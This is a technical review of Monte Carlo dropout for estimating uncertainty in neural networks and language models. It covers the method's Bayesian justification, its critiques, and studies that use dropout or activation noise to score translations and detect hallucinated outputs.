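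The proof shows that, with the right weight decay, minimising the usual dropout objective amounts to minimising an approximate version of the variational one. It doesn't show that the best available q is close to the true posterior. Training finds a good q among the distributions that dropout masks can produce, but all of them may be poor matches for the posterior. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), some researchers deny that the method is Bayesian, because q fails to converge to the true posterior in test cases where the exact answer is known.

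The derivation also contains several approximations. Gal and Ghahramani start from a deep Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole functions, and replace it with a network with a finite number of hidden units. Their formula for the weight penalty relies on that number being large.

The penalty, the KL divergence between q and the prior, is infinite under dropout because q puts all its probability on separate points, one for each mask, while a Gaussian prior gives any single point a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, with a standard deviation so small (10⁻³³ in their example) that a computer in effect rounds the noise to zero. In the *Deep Insights* chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal instead treats the weights as discrete. Computers can represent only finitely many numbers, so a prior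 over those numbers gives each point some probability. This removes the infinite term without changing the gradients used in training. In *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) propose a different objective, the quasi-KL divergence, and show that it is the limit of both approaches.

Even with a perfect q, using a limited number of masks would still introduce error. Gal and Ghahramani also warn that the predictions may cluster around many separate values, in which case their mean and variance describe them only roughly.

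### Two ways to score a generated text

The Bayesian formula extends to a text by treating the whole sequence as y. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) writes the prediction as an integral over weights, with the product of all the token probabilities inside it. Strictly, then, the same draw of the weights should be used for the whole sequence. Standard dropout layers draw a separate mask for each token position, so common implementations also depart from the formula in this respect.

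Fomicheva and colleagues define two kinds of dropout score for translation, and both carry over to other generated text. One keeps the output fixed and scores it repeatedly:

1. Generate an output y for the input x, normally with dropout off.
2. Switch dropout on and run x and y through the network together, reading off the probability of each token in y.
3. Calculate the sequence log-probability of y from them, and call it s₁.
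4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new masks to get s₂, …, s_N.

The dropout mean and dropout variance are then

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

variance = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²) / N − mean²

Because the text already exists, the network can score all its tokens in one pass and doesn't have to generate them one by one.

It may seem natural to use only the variance, since it measures disagreement. The following two outputs show why that can mislead.

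| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities in five passes | −0.40, −0.42, −0.41, −0.39, −0.43 | −1.49, −1.51, −1.50, −1.48, −1.52 |
| Dropout mean | −0.41 | −1.50 |
| Dropout variance | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Typical token probability (e to the power of the mean) | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The two outputs have the same variance because the masks change their scores by the same amounts. A detector that uses only the variance therefore can't distinguish them, even though every masked network gives B's tokens much lower probabilities. The mean is lower for B, which could be because B is wrong or because it is one of many acceptable phrasings.

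Logarithms also distort the variance. If dropout masks change a token's probability from 0.98 to 0.99, its logarithm changes by 0.01. An equal change in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the logarithm by 0.69. A few unlikely tokens can therefore account for most of the variance.

The dropout mean already reflects some disagreement between masks. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 under one mask and 0.1 under another. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian formula averages the probabilities and gives 0.5. The dropout mean averages the logarithms and gives −1.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30. If both masks had given 0.5, the two methods would have agreed. The dropout mean is somewhat stricter than the Bayesian average because it falls when masks disagree, even if the average probability stays the same.

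Fomicheva and colleagues also combine the two numbers into one score, 1 − mean/variance. With log-probabilities, this has an odd property. A scores about 2,051 and B about 7,501, so at equal variance the score rises as an output becomes less probable. At equal means, it falls as the masks disagree more. Low probability and disagreement are both supposed to be warning signs, yet they push the score in opposite directions. (With ordinary probabilities, which are positive, they would push it in the same direction.)

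The mean also takes fewer passes to estimate than the variance. For output A, 5 passes give the mean to within about 0.006. If the log-probabilities are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 71% of the true variance with 5 passes and still 26% with 30, so a ranking by variance may depend a good deal on which dropout masks were sampled.

The other kind of score measures the differences among N new outputs generated with dropout on. Fomicheva and colleagues calculate the average similarity over all pairs of outputs using Meteor, which measures how well the words of two texts match. Suppose three outputs answer a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra", "Canberra" and "Sydney". If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the three pairs score 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.33.

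If each pass uses greedy decoding, all the differences between outputs come from the dropout masks. If the model samples its tokens instead, sampling also causes differences, so the score partly measures data uncertainty. Comparing outputs by matching words can also count a change of phrasing as a change of answer. Grouping the outputs by meaning, as in semantic entropy, would reduce this problem.

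Output diversity measures uncertainty about the question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. To judge a particular answer, one can compare the new outputs with it or rescore it under the dropout masks. Rescoring does not show what else the masked networks would have written.

### Splitting the entropy

Dropout mean and dropout variance use only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The entropy split described earlier, which divides total uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty, uses the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. It also requires several plausible versions of the model, which dropout passes can supply.

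Take one position in a text, and let qₙ(v) be the probability that pass n gives to token v. Averaging over the N passes gives q̄(v). The total uncertainty is the entropy of this average:

H(q̄) = −Σᵥ q̄(v) · log q̄(v)

Since q̄ is an average over passes, the same quantity is

H(q̄) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ qₙ(v) · log q̄(v)

The expected entropy, which estimates the data uncertainty, is the average of the entropies of the separate passes:

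(1/N) Σₙ H(qₙ) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ qₙ(v) · log qₙ(v)

Subtracting it from the total leaves

(1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ qₙ(v) · log [qₙ(v) / q̄(v)]

The mutual information between the token and the dropout mask is the average KL divergence between each pass's distribution and the average of those distributions. It equals the amount by which knowing the mask would reduce uncertainty about the token. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every pass gives the same distribution.

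Suppose there are two possible tokens, and two passes give them probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9. The average is 0.5/0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats (using natural logarithms). Each pass on its own has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both passes give 0.5/0.5 instead, the total and expected entropy are both 0.693, and the mutual information is 0.

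Mutual information can also reveal disagreement that dropout variance misses. For example, two passes might both give "Sydney" a probability of 0.35, while one gives "Canberra" 0.60 and "Melbourne" 0.05 and the other reverses these two figures. If the output is "Sydney", the variance of its log-probability is zero, but the mutual information is 0.27 nats because the passes disagree strongly about the other two cities.

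Calculating the split exactly for a complete text would require covering every possible output, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A practical alternative is to calculate the split at each position of one fixed output and average the results, but this ignores uncertainty about outputs that would have started differently.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2018), Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues used a split into data and model uncertainty to choose informative new training examples. Only model uncertainty can shrink with more data. The algebra behind this split holds for any collection of distributions, but the mutual information measures model uncertainty only if the masked networks are a fair sample of the models that are plausible given the data.

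### Osband's objection

Ian Osband, then at Google DeepMind, and other researchers have disputed this since 2016. Model uncertainty should shrink as evidence grows. Suppose someone starts with no idea of how biased a coin is and sees five heads and five tails. By Bayes' rule, the standard deviation of their estimate of the chance of heads is 0.14. After 500 heads and 500 tails, it is 0.016. If the dropout rate is fixed, the uncertainty measured by Monte Carlo dropout may not shrink in this way.

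*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves, for an extreme case, that adding data can leave the spread of dropout's predictions unchanged. Dropout training minimises the average loss per example plus a penalty on the weights. If we copy every training example a hundred times and treat the copies as new observations, the average doesn't change, so the best weights stay the same. The dropout rate also stays the same, so the predictions are as spread out as before, whereas a Bayesian posterior would have narrowed sharply.

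They admit that the case is somewhat contrived. Real new data aren't copies, and they can change the weights and so the spread. The proof also keeps the weight penalty constant, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it should weaken as the dataset grows. But weakening the penalty doesn't fix the method, because it lets the weights grow more freely, and larger weights tend to widen the spread.

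*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) acknowledges that at a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its model uncertainty only by making its weights smaller. To reach zero uncertainty, it would need weights of zero, and then it couldn't predict anything. *BFBrain* (2023), which uses uncertainty to choose new training examples in rounds, concludes that comparing uncertainty estimates made at a fixed rate between rounds would be unprincipled at best.

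If the spread is twice as wide as it should be for every input, the outputs are still ranked in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. To detect errors, the spread needs to be wider on inputs where the model is more likely to be wrong. Copying the dataset provides little evidence about this, but experiments with gaps in the training data test it more directly.

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) fitted a network to twenty noisy points with a gap in the middle and found dropout's uncertainty estimates unsatisfactory. Inside the gap, the average prediction lay far outside the range of the data. The curves from individual dropout masks were implausibly spiky, and the uncertainty fell to almost zero where there were data. They believe the average was so far off in the gap because dropout only perturbs a single fitted network. They add that other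 methods assuming constant noise could share some of these faults.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a similar test with 15, 50 and 150 training points. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain in the gap in the data and beyond its edges. The spread of the dropout network's predictions stayed nearly constant, and was sometimes narrower where there were no data. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 points, the dropout network made large errors in the region it had never seen, but its spread was no wider there. This is a worse fault in an error detector than a spread that doesn't shrink with more data.

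The result may not hold for much larger networks. Djupskås and colleagues used two hidden layers, with 32 units each for one-dimensional problems and 124 each for two-dimensional ones. Gal and Ghahramani used four or five layers of 1,024 units to predict carbon dioxide levels from about 200 data points. Far beyond the training data, their dropout networks made implausible predictions but showed uncertainty about them. The amount of uncertainty varied with the network's design, and for a network with a different activation function, the graph shows eight standard deviations to make it visible. Gal also reports in *Deep Insights* that networks with more parameters seem to give better uncertainty estimates. Still, a score that changes this much with the network's design is hard to rely on. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* likewise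 found that Monte Carlo dropout was unstable when the dropout rate, the length of training or the number of parameters changed, and that it was consistently poor at detecting unusual inputs.

### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

The reply to Osband's objection is to let the data determine the dropout rate. The simplest method is to train networks with different rates and keep the one that assigns the highest probability to held-out data. But if each layer has its own rate, the number of networks to train grows quickly. Five candidate rates for each of 12 layers give 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations.

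Concrete Dropout, the method that Gal, Hron and Kendall propose, learns the rate of each layer during training, along with the weights. It does this by restoring a part of the KL penalty that ordinary dropout can ignore because it is constant when the rate is fixed:

−(K/N) · H(r), where H(r) = −r · log r − (1 − r) · log(1 − r)

Here K is the number of units feeding the layer and N is the number of training examples. H(r) is largest at r = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly when K is large. As N grows, the pull weakens and fitting the data matters more. Random masks make the data harder to fit, so the rate falls.

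Training adjusts numbers by following gradients, which doesn't work for a mask that jumps between 0 and 1. Concrete Dropout therefore uses a smooth substitute. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

z = sigmoid( [log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. In this formula, a z near 1 means that the unit drops out. With r = 0.2, u = 0.5 gives a z of about 0.000001 and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997. The switch happens around u = 0.8, so the unit drops out about 20% of the time, as it should, but z now changes smoothly with r.

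To test this, Gal, Hron and Kendall generated data from a straight line with added noise and trained networks on between 10 and 10,000 points. The model uncertainty fell as the number of points grew, while the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the layer. So the spread can shrink with more data, at least in a simple problem where the test data resemble the training data.

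Gal proves a stronger result for linear regression in *Deep Insights*. As the amount of data grows without limit, the best dropout rate goes to zero and q narrows to a single set of weights. There is no matching proof for deep networks. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the long run, but doesn't guarantee how quickly it improves or how far the approximation is from exact Bayesian inference on a given dataset.

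Optimising the dropout rate can also make predictions worse. The training objective is a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the data, and Gal tested whether a better bound meant better predictions on new data. It did for two of the three assumed noise levels, but for the third, a rate of 0.5 had a better bound than no dropout and still gave test data a lower probability. The mismatch disappeared when Gal repeated the experiment with far more data. It may have arisen because the penalty had too much influence when data were scarce relative to the size of the network.

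Developers can also adjust the dropout rate after training. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) describes a way to do this for Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers around 1 instead of switching them off completely. The method uses a held-out calibration set to widen a spread that is too narrow. This should help most when the size of the spread is wrong. If the spread is equally wide for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a single new rate is unlikely to fix how the inputs rank by uncertainty.

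### Ensembles and Laplace approximations

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Its uncertainty is the disagreement between the networks, and the entropy split works the same way as for dropout passes. Some ensembles also use the bootstrap, which gives each network its own random resample of the training data.

Masked networks all share one set of stored weights, so their estimates tend to vary less than those of an ensemble, whose networks can settle on quite different solutions. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, lists this lower diversity as a weakness of dropout. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks from several random starts, the uncertainty did grow in the gaps, much as it had for the Bayesian methods. However, this requires several rounds of training, which is impractical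 for most users of large language models. Osband, Blundell and colleagues reduced the computation by training one network with a shared body and ten separate output branches, although sharing makes the branches less diverse.

A Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and treats its weights as the peak of the posterior. It fits a Gaussian distribution around them, narrow in directions where small changes to the weights make the fit much worse and wide where they make little difference. Each additional training example adds to the total loss and generally sharpens the peak, so the Gaussian narrows with more data without anyone having to tune a dropout rate. The method also works for networks trained without dropout. However, the full calculation needs a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Practical versions keep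 only part of the matrix or apply the method to a few layers. Like dropout, a Laplace approximation considers only weights near a single solution.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues note that many popular language models have no dropout. One can still insert random masks into such a model, but the variational argument no longer applies, because the weights were not trained with those masks. A large spread may then show only that the network performs poorly when units are missing. Their method instead adds small random noise to the activations, without retraining, and treats each noisy version of the model as a sample from a distribution of models centred on the trained one.

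## How dropout scores have performed in translation systems and language models

Some of the most detailed tests of dropout scores on generated text date from 2020 to 2022 and used translation systems. These systems suited the method because their developers had trained them with dropout. The masked networks at inference therefore resembled the ones in training, which is a condition of Gal and Ghahramani's argument. Professional translators judged the outputs, which makes the results more trustworthy than many later ones based on automatic labels. But each system did only one task and was tiny by current standards (one had 77 million parameters), and many of today's language models have no dropout layers.

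### Predicting the quality of a translation

Fomicheva and colleagues tested systems for six language pairs, with training data ranging from 564,000 sentence pairs for Nepali–English to 23.7 million for English–German. Each system translated sentences from Wikipedia, and translators rated the results from 0 to 100. The test set had 1,000 translations per language pair. Each translation received six ratings, which the researchers averaged after correcting for how strict each rater was. For the dropout scores, they ran 30 passes at a dropout rate of 0.3, as in training. More than ten passes made very little difference on their development data.

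The table gives the Pearson correlation between scores and ratings, which is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Unlike AUROC, it doesn't require a boundary between right and wrong, which suits translation because most translations are neither perfect nor useless. The sign of the variance is reversed because high variance should mean a poor translation. "Output similarity" is the average Meteor similarity among 30 new translations generated with dropout on.

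| Language pair | Training pairs (millions) | Sequence log-probability | Dropout mean | Dropout variance | Output similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali–English | 0.56 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.299 | 0.600 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.65 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.307 | 0.513 |
| Estonian–English | 0.88 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.356 | 0.612 |
| Romanian–English | 3.9 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.332 | 0.669 |
| English–Chinese | 22.6 | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.313 |
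| English–German | 23.7 | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.164 | 0.172 |

The dropout mean beat the sequence log-probability for every language pair. The gain was largest for Estonian, where the dropout mean accounts for about 41% of the variation in ratings and the log-probability for 24% (these are squared correlations). For Estonian, the dropout mean also performed about as well as a quality estimator built on the language model BERT, which the researchers had trained on 7,000 rated translations and which had a correlation of 0.635. For Romanian, the trained estimator was clearly better, at 0.763.

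Nearly all of the English–German translations were good, with an average rating of 85 and half of the ratings between about 81 and 93. There was little variation to predict, so the low figures for this pair don't necessarily mean that the dropout scores work badly on it.

Dropout variance had the lowest correlation of the four scores for all six pairs. According to Fomicheva and colleagues, this is because the variance does not reflect the probability the model assigns to the translation. The variance may also depend on length, because random effects on individual tokens partly cancel out when a score averages over many of them. A long, bad translation could therefore have a lower variance than a short, good one. The combined score, 1 − mean/variance, did worse than the dropout mean alone for every pair.

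Output similarity did best for the two pairs with the least training data, and one of the Estonian examples shows how it works. The source sentence is about people fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The system translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, one version replaced the candle with a penny, another replaced it with a carpenter, and a third mentioned a chicken's gavel and a coffin. By contrast, a good translation about a split between internal and external viewpoints barely changed, apart from an occasional "gap" in place of "split". The drawback is the computation needed to generate 30 new translations.

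The researchers also checked whether the scores drop on unfamiliar text. They compared sentences from the same sources as the Estonian system's training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences that differed most from that data. The average sequence log-probability barely changed, from −0.440 to −0.445. The dropout mean fell significantly (in the statistical sense), from −0.592 to −0.685, which corresponds to a drop in the typical token probability from about 0.55 to 0.50. This result is better for dropout than the one Djupskås and colleagues got with their small regression networks, although they measured the spread and not the mean. The comparison is weaker evidence about error detection than the correlations, because it only compares averages and a system can translate an unfamiliar sentence well.

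### Finding hallucinated translations

Two years later, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) found in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* that dropout did worse than the plain sequence log-probability at detecting the very worst outputs of a German–English translation system. They trained the system on two thirds of a dataset of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest, about 1.3 million sentences after cleaning.

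A translation counted as a hallucination only if it was detached from the German source. Some hallucinations repeated the same phrase over and over. Others were fluent but had little or nothing to do with the source. For example, the system translated a sentence about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A wrong name or a missing clause counted as an error but not as a hallucination, because the translation was still based on the source.

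Hallucinations are so rare that a random sample of translations would have contained very few. The researchers therefore ran ten detection methods, took translations that each method rated among the worst, and had professional translators annotate 3,415 of them. Although at least one method had flagged each of these translations, 2,048 (60%) were correct, while 1,073 had less serious errors and 294 were hallucinations.

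Their dropout detector generated ten new translations with dropout on and measured their average similarity to the original translation. It found a good share of the hallucinations and did much better on them than on less severe errors, so hallucinated translations tend to be unstable. But the sequence log-probability found more hallucinations without extra passes, including most of those the dropout detector found. Log-probability also performed as well as COMET, a trained quality metric that can't be used on new text because it compares the output with a human translation.

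The annotators never saw hallucinations that all ten methods rated as unsuspicious, so the dataset can rank the methods against each other but can't show how many hallucinations the log-probability misses. It may well miss some. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala–English translation, warns that the sequence log-probability often reflects how natural a sentence is in the target language instead of how faithful it is to the source. A stock sentence about friendly hotel staff could therefore get a high log-probability even if it has nothing to do with the source.

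Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) calculated AUROC on the same translations in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, counting 323 of them as hallucinations. Sequence log-probability scored 0.830 on all hallucinations and 0.935 on those that were fluent but completely unrelated to the source, so it did catch most of the latter in this dataset.

They also tested a more direct measure, which traces how much of each output token comes from the source sentence and how much from the translation so far. It scored 0.849 on all hallucinations and 0.987 on the completely unrelated ones. Even a small lead over the log-probability matters when hallucinations are rare. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the completely unrelated translations, 67% of the flagged outputs were real cases, compared with 31% for the log-probability. A separate model that compares the meaning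 of sentences across languages did best on all hallucinations, at 0.917.

### Why dropout won one comparison and lost the other

The two translation studies had different goals. Fomicheva and colleagues wanted a score that tracks quality over the whole range, from perfect translations to useless ones. Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to find the few disastrous translations among more than a million, and set each detector to flag only the worst-scoring 0.4%. A score that is better at separating decent translations from mediocre ones may be no better at finding the disastrous ones.

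They also tested different dropout scores. The dropout mean, which beat the log-probability for all six language pairs, does not appear in the hallucination study. The detector that lost there measures word overlap between translations, much like output similarity, whose advantage was less consistent. Output similarity led the log-probability by 0.126 for Estonian but by only 0.022 for Romanian, and was behind it for English–German. The system in the hallucination study had about 3.9 million sentence pairs to train on, as many as the Romanian one, so it isn't surprising that the dropout score brought no gain. (Language pairs differ in many other ways, so this is only a rough guide.)

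The studies support using the log-probability first, because it requires no extra computation, and using the dropout mean to rank translations by quality if there is enough compute for 10 or more extra passes. They don't show whether the dropout mean would also beat the log-probability at finding hallucinations.

### Regenerating flagged translations

Dropout proved more useful for repairing translations than for flagging them. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations flagged by sequence log-probability. For each one, they generated ten alternatives with dropout on and kept the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third of the original number.

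They attribute most hallucinations to bad luck during generation rather than a deep fault in the model, since slightly different versions of the same network can translate the sentence properly. Translations completely unrelated to the source were the hardest to repair, possibly because they stem from sentences the system memorised in training. Almost all flagged translations that were already correct stayed correct, so false alarms did little harm beyond wasting computation.

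COMET-QE is a surprising choice for picking the best of ten candidate translations, because it was one of the worst hallucination detectors in the same study. When the researchers kept only the translations that both COMET-QE and the log-probability flagged, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that the log-probability had caught. COMET-QE still picked candidates well enough, and slightly better than the log-probability did.

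The 85% isn't a general success rate, because a third of the flagged translations were already fine. Dale and colleagues used a harder set of 200 sentences, in which 55% of the original translations were hallucinations and only 20% were correct. The same procedure raised the correct share to 54%. Choosing translations with the cross-lingual meaning model gave 56%, and choosing them by how much of the output came from the source gave 49%. The two studies also had different people judge the translations under different instructions, which may also explain part of the gap.

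Dale and colleagues compared dropout with other ways of producing varied candidate translations, including ordinary sampling and search methods designed for diversity, on 600 sentences. Dropout combined with beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step, clearly gave the best results. The quality of the chosen translation was still rising after ten candidates, so a system with computation to spare could generate more.

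### Noise instead of dropout

Liu and colleagues, who add noise to the activations of models built without dropout, also tested dropout on such a model. They randomly dropped 1% of the outputs of the MLPs (the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately) in the upper layers of a Llama 2 chat model. The model answered each multiple-choice question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, ten times. Its accuracy fell from 70.11% to 67.50%, a loss of about 32 questions out of 1,221. With noise instead of dropout, accuracy was 70.83%.

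The paper's explanation is that noise shifts the activations slightly but preserves the information in them, whereas dropout can delete information the model needs. The paper gives no AUROC for dropout, though, so the experiment shows that dropout damages the answers but not whether it detects errors any worse than noise does.

The noise method works as follows:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers, each between 0 and a small maximum such as 0.07.
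2. Add this vector to the MLP activations in roughly the top third of the layers, for every token.
3. Let the model write an answer, sampling its tokens as usual.
4. Repeat with new random vectors until there are ten answers.
5. Count how often each final answer occurs, and calculate the entropy of these frequencies.

The method uses one random vector for all the chosen layers because each layer adds its result to a running total, and separate vectors would partly cancel out. In a test with Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, AUROC was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with separate vectors and 0.827 with a shared one.

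The detector classifies each question as a whole rather than its individual answers, and a question counts as a hallucination if the most common of its ten answers is wrong. With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, noise raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761, while accuracy stayed about the same (23.64% without noise and 24.09% with it). The table shows AUROC without and with noise for all six models.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
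|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise never lowered the score. The gains were about 0.02 to 0.07 on arithmetic and at most 0.02 on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise builds up over the steps of written reasoning, which the short trivia answers don't have. On TriviaQA they also tried noise with five other measures of disagreement, including semantic entropy, and each improved by 0.005 to 0.018.

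The results suggest that noise does more than make the answers more random, which a higher sampling temperature would also do. (Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens.) On GSM8K, AUROC stopped improving when the temperature rose from 0.8 to 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 improved it further. The entropy of the answers with only noise and the entropy with only sampling had a correlation of 0.58 across questions, so each contains information that the other lacks.

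It's less clear whether the paper is right that the noise measures model uncertainty. The researchers used validation data to pick the amount of noise for each model and dataset, whereas in a Bayesian posterior the training data would determine it. The method therefore needs some labelled examples, though no training. A more modest explanation of its success is that answers that stay the same under small disturbances inside the model are more often right. With a single noise level for all three datasets, the AUROC for Llama 3.2 on GSM8K was 0.799 instead of 0.827, which is still better than with no noise.

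Adding the noise takes no noticeable extra time, but generating ten answers does. The method is an improvement for people who already sample repeatedly, but it doesn't replace a score that needs only one answer.

### Small classifiers under dropout

Even models with dropout layers can lose accuracy when dropout is on. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) tested 19 models with 4 million to 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned each model to make a yes-or-no decision rather than generate text. The model had to decide either whether an answer fits a question about a Wikipedia passage or whether a sentence is the true continuation of a short scene.

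Ten of the 19 models were less accurate with dropout at a rate of 0.1 than with dropout off. The worst affected, a version of RoBERTa already trained for question answering, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than chance. The researchers suspect that such specialised models depend on finely tuned internal patterns that dropout disrupts.

The abstract overstates the accuracy loss. It reports "severe accuracy degradation" in 53% of the models, but that figure includes every model that lost any accuracy. The fifth-largest loss was 4.4 percentage points, so half of the ten models that lost accuracy lost no more than that. The abstract also mentions 1,000 test samples, but the methods section divides 1,000 examples into 800 for training and 200 for testing, so a loss of one percentage point amounts to two decisions.

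A bigger problem is how the study measures accuracy. Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the predictions of all the passes before choosing an answer. Caiado and Hahsler instead calculated the accuracy of each of 100 passes and averaged those accuracies, so their figures describe a typical single pass rather than the combined prediction, which is often more accurate. The accuracy of one model, ALBERT, also varied between repeated passes with dropout off, even though these should be identical.

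The study's other main finding is that dropout harms memory but hardly affects reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models could barely continue scenes better than chance even without dropout. At the highest dropout rates, average accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell from 79% to 53%, while accuracy on the scenes stayed at about 50%, which is what guessing gives on both tasks. The study measures whether predictions stay accurate and stable, but doesn't test whether unstable predictions are more often wrong. Its results therefore show little more than the need to check a classifier's accuracy before using dropout on it.

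*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to improve calibration in classifiers of the same kind. It measures how much each token's vector changes under dropout and weakens the influence of unstable tokens on the rest of the computation. Averaged over three tasks, calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.096. However, temperature scaling did better on data like the training data, and it needs only one pass. It divides a model's raw scores by a single constant chosen on held-out examples. The researchers present their method as an addition to temperature scaling and leave text generators to future work.

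### Dropout in a model that checks another

A dropout score can also come from a second model, a checker, that evaluates the generator's output. Variation across dropout masks then measures the checker's uncertainty and doesn't show what happened inside the generator. The two methods are easy to confuse because both produce a suspicion score for a generated text. Only the checker needs dropout layers, so this method can be used even if the generator has none or is only available through an interface.

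Chundru and Biswas built a checker of this kind from DeBERTa, a small language model, in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). The checker takes a source text, a prompt and a response, and estimates the probability that the response is a hallucination. They trained and tested it on HaluEval, a collection of question answering, dialogue and summarisation examples.

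Averaging 20 dropout passes raised the checker's accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, or about 86 more correct decisions on 4,500 test examples. AUROC rose only from 0.977 to 0.978, so dropout hardly changed how the checker ranked the responses and mainly moved some borderline cases to the correct side of the threshold. Choosing a better threshold for a single pass might have achieved a similar gain with a twentieth of the compute, but the paper doesn't test this.

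High scores on HaluEval are also weak evidence that a checker can detect natural errors. ChatGPT was instructed to write the false responses in the collection, and they can contain clues that they are false. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text, the checker's F1 score on question answering (which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct) fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. It could evidently spot most of the false answers without checking them against the source. On summaries, removing the source text lowered the score by 24%.

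The checker performed poorly in a new field. On SciFact, which pairs biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts, its AUROC was 0.515, and it labelled nearly every claim a hallucination. A model pretrained on biomedical papers reached 0.808 after training on 484 SciFact examples, although that figure is imprecise because the test set had only 106 examples. SciFact would have been a good test of dropout, because the spread of the dropout scores should grow on unfamiliar material, but the paper gives no dropout results for it.

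Another checker got no benefit from dropout. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a language model to estimate whether other models' answers are correct. Five dropout passes gave an AUROC of 0.859, the same as a single ordinary pass. According to the paper, the likely reason is that the checker was trained with LoRA, a common method for adapting large models with less compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, called an adapter. Dropout in the adapter changes the computation too little to produce a useful spread. Five passes are also few, but more would be unlikely to help if the dropout masks barely change the result.

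### Dropout in larger generators

If *Pinocchio*'s explanation is right, it also matters to people who hope to get dropout scores from a large generator by fine-tuning it with an adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares its own method with this approach, applying dropout to an adapter-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on competition mathematics. The model solved 50.0% of the problems, with a calibration error of 11.9% over the written reasoning. Using four passes required roughly four times as much computation for inference. These figures don't measure how well dropout separates wrong solutions from right ones.

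Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, use dropout to decide what a model should learn from. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The researchers measure how much each model's predictions disagree across dropout masks, using the mutual information between the predicted token and the mask. If the disagreement is unusually high for the teacher but not for the student, they skip the training step, because they assume the teacher is unreliable there. The students improved in several tests, which suggests that the disagreement carries some information about quality. But the researchers evaluate only the finished student, and don't check whether the disagreement matches the teacher's mistakes.

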